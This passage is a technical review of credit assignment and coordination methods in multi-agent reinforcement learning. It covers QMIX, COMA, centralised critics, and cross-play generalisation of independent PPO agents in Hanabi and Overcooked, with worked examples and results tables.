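QMIX keeps its mixing weights non-negative so that the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Separate networks compute these weights from the full state, so an agent's share of the credit can depend on the situation. During training, the error that reaches each agent's network is multiplied by the derivative of the joint value with respect to that agent's value. In VDN, this derivative is always 1.

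A small game in the 2018 paper *QMIX* shows how the method can improve on VDN. Agent 1's first move leads to one of two states, where each agent then chooses A or B. In the first state, the team's reward is always 7. In the second, it is 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN sums the agents' values. If the agents try all four combinations equally often, the best fit of this kind gives (B, B) a value of 6.5, so VDN selects the certain 7. QMIX can give each agent a value of 0 for A and 1 for B, then map totals of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 8, so it finds the reward of 8.

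As the climbing game showed, neither method can represent the action values of a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Rashid and colleagues note that a later method, QTRAN, can represent these values but is hard to train and performs poorly on StarCraft.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA assigns credit in a policy gradient method by estimating how much worse or better the team would have done if one agent had acted differently. The idea comes from difference rewards, which subtract the reward the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken some default action. Calculating them usually requires extra simulations and a suitable default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, instead train a centralised critic $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ that values joint actions, and compare the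 action taken with the average over agent $i$'s own policy:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i'))$$

The teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ are the same in both terms. Amato describes this as computing a difference reward from a learned critic. The baseline doesn't depend on the action agent $i$ took, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected update. To reduce computation, the critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s actions, rather than one for every joint action.

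If both agents in the example above act at random, the average reward is 4, which both IPPO's and MAPPO's critics would predict.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Reward minus 4 | COMA, agent 1 | COMA, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up, delivers | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Picks up, waits | −1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Waits, delivers | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Waits, waits | −4 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The ordinary baseline discourages agent 1 from picking up when agent 2 waits and rewards agent 1 for waiting when agent 2 delivers. COMA gives picking up the same positive advantage whether agent 2 waits or delivers. A centralised critic that predicts only the state's value therefore doesn't solve credit assignment by itself.

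Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles where units could see only as far as they could shoot. All the agents shared weights. They ran each method 35 times, and the table shows the average win rates in per cent.

| Battle | Local critic, state values | Local critic, action values | Central critic, state values | Central critic, action values | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
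| Five marines | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| Five wraiths | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| Two dragoons, three zealots | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns differ in the baseline, which added 4 to 10 points. Replacing a local critic with a centralised one added 4 to 47 points, so most of the improvement over independent learning came from the critic. The critic comparison is less controlled, though, because the local critics shared layers with the policy while the centralised ones had their own network.

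COMA's weak results in the EPyMARL benchmark suggest that removing the noise from teammates' actions isn't enough. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) points to the noise from the agent's own exploration, which COMA's baseline doesn't minimise. Suppose an agent has two actions, one worth 10 more than the other, and takes the better one 90% of the time. If one parameter controls the log-odds of this choice, COMA's update is 0.1 after the common action and 8.1 after the rare one, averaging 0.9. The paper's optimal baseline weights each action's value by the squared size of its gradient as well as its probability. Here it gives an update of exactly 0.9 every time. An approximate version improved both COMA and a multi-agent form of PPO on StarCraft and simulated robots.

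### What memory can recover

Better credit assignment doesn't give an agent the information it can't observe. Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, shows how much reward a team can lose without that information. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. When both agents listen, the team receives a reward of −2, and each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors.

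*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) analyses a policy in which both agents listen twice, then each opens the door that seems safer to it, or a random door if it heard one sound from each side. Without memory, an agent can be at most 85% sure where the tiger is. If it remembers two matching sounds, it can be 97% sure, but it still doesn't know what its partner heard. The agents open different doors in 25.5% of episodes, and the policy earns −16.2 on average. If they pooled their four sounds and opened the same door, they would earn about 11.8 with the same amount of listening. A better policy would narrow this gap, but training with a centralised critic wouldn't let either agent know what the other had heard, because the agents act without the critic.

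*Investigation* tested deep independent learners with and without memory in environments from PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent tasks. In Simple Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only its partner knows, so they have to communicate. After six million steps, independent DQN and PPO, both without memory, scored below the multi-agent methods. Recurrent independent DQN far outperformed the plain version and matched the multi-agent methods. MAPPO did equally well with and without recurrence, which suggests that agents can play this game well without memory, and that recurrence mainly made it easier for DQN to learn.

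But in Space Invaders, where the agents could see everything, the recurrent versions of both DQN and MAPPO did worse than the plain ones. The DQN comparison is hard to interpret because the two versions came from different code libraries, and only the plain one included three common improvements to the algorithm. The missing improvements could explain why recurrent DQN did worse in Space Invaders, and they make its success in Simple Reference more impressive. The study used five seeds, did no tuning and never ran IPPO with recurrence, so it can't show whether recurrence would help there.

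MAPPO also had the highest score in Space Invaders. The study attributes this to the MAPPO critic's knowledge of joint actions, but the critic as Yu and colleagues defined it doesn't receive actions. Both players already saw the whole game, so differences in code or settings are a more likely explanation.

### What a centralised critic changes in theory

Lyu and colleagues prove the earlier point that an accurate local critic averages a centralised critic's values over everything the agent can't observe. If $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ are the histories and actions of the whole team, then

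$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\right]$$

Accurate centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected policy update, so a centralised critic has no bias to correct and can't prevent relative overgeneralisation.

A centralised critic can, however, make individual updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which two agents prepare breakfast. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If the second agent picks milk or vodka with equal probability, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink, so the average is the same but the variance rises from 0 to 2.25. Lyu and colleagues prove that the variance is never lower with a centralised critic than with a local one, and Kuba and colleagues show that the upper bound on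 the extra variance grows linearly with the number of agents.

The theorem doesn't imply that MAPPO's updates are noisier than IPPO's, because it covers algorithms that use the critic differently. Lyu and colleagues analyse updates that multiply the policy gradient by the critic's value for an action. IPPO and MAPPO rely heavily on the rewards the team received and subtract the critic's prediction from them. Those rewards contain noise from hidden events, and a critic that knows about the events can remove more of it. This is why a centralised critic made updates less noisy in the earlier example of the hidden enemy.

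The proofs also assume perfectly trained critics, and a centralised critic may be easier to train. Cereal with milk always earns 3, but the local value of cereal rises from 1.5 to 2.7 as the second agent goes from choosing milk 50% of the time to 90%. A local critic has to keep relearning that value. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore describes the choice as a trade-off: a centralised critic gives less biased values but makes policy updates noisier.

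Lyu and colleagues use Dec-Tiger to demonstrate another weakness of critics that receive only the current state. Such a critic receives the tiger's location but not what the agents have heard. Under the listen-twice policy, it assigns listening a value of −18.2 in every state. But if both agents have already heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door yields about 17.9. (The paper gives 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for listening.) The critic's values don't capture the benefit of gathering information, so its updates can be biased. Giving it the agents' histories as well as the state removes this bias.

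### Learning joint actions in a table

Atif and colleagues tested centralisation without neural networks in their pursuit study, where central Q-learners did worse than independent ones. All the agents saw one another's positions, so the central learners differed in having a table of joint actions, not in having more information. Predators and prey each used either method, which gave four pairings. The researchers ran each pairing with three combinations of speed, with and without stamina limits, and with ten seeds per condition.

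Central Q-learning was significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make two captures, and its prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. Testing the roles separately mattered because, when both teams use the same method, weak predators lengthen the chase and weak prey shorten it, so the two effects partly cancel.

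Sharing rewards accounted for part of the performance loss. When Atif and colleagues gave independent learners their team's summed reward, which the central learners already used, chases at equal speed on the small grid lasted 3.3 steps longer. Switching to a joint table added another 4.3 steps. Training five times as long roughly doubled the total gap, so limited experience doesn't seem to explain the gap on that grid.

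Lack of experience was a much greater problem on the large grid. In 87–94% of their visits to a state, central learners had never tried the action they rated best, compared with 51–82% for independent learners. Values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked better than most tried ones and often tied. In the usual code, independent learners choose the first tied action and central learners choose at random. Giving both the same tie-breaking rule was enough to reverse which type of learner had shorter chases in four of the six settings. The main comparisons therefore break all ties at random.

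The study has limits beyond letting one predator capture prey alone. Atif and colleagues didn't tune the learning settings for each method, and they gave all agents extra rewards based on the distance between predators and prey. Without these extra rewards, the gap at equal speed shrank to at most 1.4 steps when both teams used the same method. The results show that joint-action learning can be a disadvantage, but they provide little evidence about centralised critics, which usually leave each agent with its own policy.

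### When central information has helped

Central information has helped most clearly in tasks where agents can't observe something important, like the TABX scenario with blind spots. It can also help by making values easier to learn. On StarCraft, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX needed both the full state and a flexible mixing network to do consistently well. Lyu and colleagues found that, on most of the SMAC maps they tested, COMA did best with a critic that received only the state. They attribute this to the maps, which rarely require agents to remember much, so leaving the agents' histories out of the critic introduces little bias.

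In tasks that require memory, the critic should receive both histories and the state. Lyu and colleagues found that a critic with both clearly beat critics with only one of them in a predator–prey task, and they recommend using both as the default for unfamiliar problems.

Adding only the teammates' histories to a centralised critic made no difference in most of the tasks and sometimes did harm. In Dec-Tiger, agents trained with this critic stopped listening and immediately opened the same door. This earns −15 on average, slightly better than the listen-twice policy, but agents with local critics did better. The centralised critic also fell behind on a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, when the grid grew from 6×6 to 12×12.

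Centralised critics did not reliably produce cooperation either. In a box-pushing task, two agents could earn a reward of 10 at a nearby target or 100 at a distant one. Agents trained with local critics went to the nearby target, as did agents whose critics used the whole team's histories. Agents trained with a state-only critic reached the distant target, but Lyu and colleagues suggest this was a lucky effect of that critic's bias. In a recycling task where large items required two agents, the agents did not learn to collect those items with any of the critics. Lyu and colleagues recommend local critics when no simulator is available to supply global information.

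## Do agents trained with independent PPO work with partners they have not met?

The scores so far come from agents playing with the teammates they trained with. Such a score can depend on a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only because the whole team makes it. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. One training run produces a pair that always keeps left, and another produces a pair that always keeps right. Each pair scores 1, but a robot from one pair scores 0 with a robot from the other.

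A self-play score measures agents with partners from their own training run, and a cross-play score measures them with partners from another run. If $\pi_{1,A}$ is the policy that run 1 produced for agent A, the cross-play score of two runs averages both ways of mixing them:

$$J_{\text{XP}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_{1,A}, \pi_{2,B}) + J(\pi_{2,A}, \pi_{1,B})\right]$$

In the corridor, both terms are 0. If many runs split evenly between the two sides, every run scores 1 in self-play, but the average cross-play score is only 0.5.

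### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together to maximize their own team's score settle on one of the nine because the reward is higher, but with a partner from another training run they can expect only about 0.11. Agents that have not met would do better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

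The same thing happens in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, a leading method for the game at the time, varying the random seed and the network's design. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one cross-play pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Their remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours differently for each agent during training, so that conventions tied to particular colours stop working. It raised the cross-play score to 15.32.

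Low cross-play scores can also arise simply because agents have experienced too few situations in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained independent Q-learners on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other, so Bob could always guess the pet correctly without a convention. Bob still failed with new partners, because he had learned only about the two bulbs lit by his training partner's favourite button.

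To find out which cause matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of PPO agents in each kitchen. They then repeated the training, starting episodes from situations recorded in games between different pairs. The agents still trained only with their own partners.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after training with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
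| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the loss in the original Overcooked therefore came from unfamiliar situations. Varied starts helped much less in OvercookedV2, the researchers' new version of the game, in which agents have a limited view and may have to tell each other the recipe. In one kitchen where only one agent can see the recipe, the self-play score was 154 and the cross-play score was −55 (the game deducts points for wrong deliveries). Varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17. Agents in this kitchen used private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter.

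### IPPO with an unseen teammate

A small study from December 2025, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025), reached a more favourable conclusion. It used the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC), in which two drones chase moving targets and two observers help find them. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too. Drones lose charge as they move and regain it by capturing targets.

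LeRoy and Kolb compared ordinary IPPO with rotating-policy training. In the rotating version, each agent had three policies, trained with PPO, DQN and A2C, and one was chosen at random for each episode, so every policy trained with varied teammates. Rotating-policy training ran for nine million steps and IPPO for three million, so that each policy got about the same amount of training. In the final test, an unfamiliar policy trained with double DQN replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode. The table shows mean rewards and standard deviations.

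| Method | Training team | One unseen teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO, separate weights | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotating-policy training | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |
| PPO, weights shared within each role | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |

Ordinary IPPO did generalise here, since its average reward didn't fall when it played with a partner it hadn't trained with. It is less clear whether rotating the policies helped. LeRoy and Kolb call the 45-point difference insignificant because the standard deviations overlap, but standard deviations measure how much rewards vary, not how uncertain the averages are. The paper doesn't report the number of episodes or training runs, but the difference would be about 1.9 standard errors with 100 independent test episodes per method and 3.8 with 400.

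The test was also mild, because three of the four agents still came from the same team, and an observer helps a drone just by spotting a target, so the drone has no signal to interpret. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO generalises because teammates that keep learning prevent an agent from relying on fixed habits. That explanation can't hold in general, because teammates also keep learning in Hanabi and Overcooked, where IPPO agents from different runs often fail when they play together.

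### A larger entropy bonus

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that raising one IPPO setting, the coefficient $c_S$ of the entropy bonus, can make separately trained Hanabi agents almost fully compatible. The bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. After training, the agents always take their most probable action, which removes the randomness that the bonus added.

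The paper explains the effect with a game in which both agents receive the payoff shown:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a small entropy bonus, agents settle on action 1 in some runs and action 2 in others. Agents trained together earn 2, but a pair from runs that settled on different actions earns −2. With a partner that picks at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn 0.33 on average, while action 3 earns 1. A large bonus keeps both agents close to random play, so action 3 becomes their first choice in every run.

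Training converges when each action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/c_S}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's value against the partner's current policy. With $c_S = 1.2$, the agents play action 3 about 44% of the time and the other two actions about 28% each. If they instead always play their most probable action, they receive a reward of 1 with any partner trained the same way.

This averaging also causes relative overgeneralisation, which leads agents away from the best joint action in the climbing game. Here, the agents also give up the highest possible payoff, but they learn a joint action that works with partners they have not met.

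Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for the coefficient, above which training ends at the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy treats interchangeable actions alike. The proof covers policies stored as tables that follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy steps of ordinary size, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture. The result also depends on PPO applying the bonus only to variety at the current step. If agents are also rewarded for reaching situations where they can vary their choices later, incompatible solutions can remain however large the coefficient is.

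In Hanabi, they trained recurrent IPPO agents four times per setting, or five times with five players:

| Players | Self-play, $c_S = 0.01$ | Cross-play, $c_S = 0.01$ | Self-play, larger $c_S$ | Cross-play, larger $c_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The larger coefficient was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. With two players, it lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. The new cross-play score beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a method designed for this purpose. Agents without memory needed much higher coefficients. In Overcooked, cross-play scores could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, while earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

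### Where the larger bonus falls short

Some good policies work only if a partner is reliable, and a large entropy bonus makes partners unreliable during training. Forkel and colleagues give an example in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can show it to Bob, which incurs a penalty. Bob earns the team 10 for guessing the pet correctly and −10 for guessing wrong. Alice can also end the game for a reward of 1. With a penalty of 3, showing the pet is worthwhile if Bob guesses correctly more than 70% of the time. With a penalty of 8, he has to be right more than 95% of the time, and Alice learned to end the game instead.

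In October 2026, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested high-entropy IPPO on three more tasks:

- **A card game.** Two players have to pick the same card out of five. The gap between self-play and cross-play stayed open even with a coefficient of 100,000, and cross-play never rose above chance.
- **Level-Based Foraging.** Every apple required both agents. Ordinary IPPO scored 0.356 in self-play and 0.229 in cross-play. Larger coefficients improved both scores and brought them close together, but self-play always stayed ahead.
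- **OvercookedV2.** In a kitchen where one agent has to infer the recipe from the other's actions, ordinary IPPO scored 167.6 and 104.2. A larger bonus raised the best cross-play score to 125.3, but the gap closed only after self-play scores had fallen substantially.

The card game is a special case because all five cards are equivalent and the IPPO agents receive no information about each other, so agents that haven't trained together have no basis for choosing the same one. The paper's own method reached 0.823 in cross-play, but it lets each agent see where its partner is attending. The other two tasks are better evidence that the Hanabi result doesn't hold everywhere.

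IPPO agents that work well with agents from other training runs may not work well with people. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) paired IPPO agents in two-player Hanabi with bots trained on human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions popular among human players.

| Partner | Ordinary IPPO | High-entropy IPPO |
|---|---|---|
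| Own training partner | 24.53 | 24.48 |
| Another run of the same method | 15.63 | 24.43 |
| Bots trained on human games | 13.60 | 11.64 |
| Will-Hanabi bot | 3.96 | 4.41 |

High-entropy agents agree almost perfectly with one another on how to play, but people play differently. Chirra and colleagues therefore call cross-play between runs a necessary but not sufficient test.

They also report that in one version of Yokai, another cooperative card game, a larger bonus raised IPPO's cross-play score from 1.6 to 4.1 while self-play stayed at 7.5. Programs that the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote for the game scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, so a Yokai player can score high and still be compatible with new partners.

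### IPPO teams as practice partners

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork study how an agent can cooperate with capable but unknown teammates. They need many different partners for training and testing, and they get them easily by running IPPO repeatedly, because separate runs learn incompatible conventions.

The software library *JaxAHT* (2026) uses IPPO to train partners for a new agent to learn with. In one of its methods, fictitious co-play, the library trains several teams with IPPO from different random seeds and saves copies of them at intervals. The early copies serve as unskilled partners and the final ones as skilled partners. The new agent learns by playing with partners drawn from this pool. The library then tests it with a separate set of teammates, including IPPO agents, hand-written programs and policies derived from human play.

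Some teammates are weak whoever they play with, so *JaxAHT* divides each score by the best known score for that teammate. An agent that scores 60 with a teammate whose best partner scores 80 gets 0.75. The best known scores can be too low, because they mostly came from PPO agents trained with a single teammate. Agents trained with a varied pool sometimes exceed these scores.

Fictitious co-play was among the three strongest methods in the library's comparison, although no method won on every task. It doesn't always help, however. Gessler and colleagues found that it scored 46 in cross-play in the OvercookedV2 kitchen where ordinary self-play agents scored −55, but only 1 in another kitchen where ordinary agents scored 36. A pool of IPPO teams also contains only conventions that agents find by maximising their own team's score, so other benchmarks add more variety. *Benchmarking the Limits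 of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines fictitious co-play with three methods that explicitly seek different behaviour, and with hand-written teammates.

### Is independent learning to blame?

In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) trained StarCraft teams with five algorithms. For each pair of algorithms, they then combined agents from two teams in every possible proportion. The table compares each algorithm's average return in unmixed teams with its average return in mixtures with the other four algorithms.

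| Algorithm | *5m_vs_6m*, own team | *5m_vs_6m*, mixed | *10m_vs_11m*, own team | *10m_vs_11m*, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 16.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| MAPPO | 18.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| VDN | 17.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| QMIX | 17.9 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |

The fifth algorithm, IQL, fell from 18.9 to 17.1 on the larger map. IPPO lost the least on both maps and MAPPO the most, mainly because MAPPO started higher. Wang and colleagues chose tasks on which separately trained teams worked poorly together and left out others, including *6h_vs_8z*, so the losses would probably be smaller across StarCraft as a whole.

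The weakness therefore seems to come mainly from agents training only with their own team. All five algorithms maximise that team's return, which doesn't distinguish between conventions that work equally well. A centralised critic or a mixing network changes how the agents learn to maximise the return, but doesn't steer them towards a convention that new partners would share. The agents in each team shared weights, however, so the comparison can't show whether agents with separate networks would be more or less adaptable.

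Chirra and colleagues kept IPPO but changed the source of its conventions. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use, and it wrote a program that follows them. They trained high-entropy IPPO agents in self-play with an extra loss that encouraged them to choose the program's actions. These agents averaged 24.28 with their own partners and 24.14 with partners from other runs. They scored 21.75 with the bots trained on human games and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which averages only 21.05 with a copy of itself.
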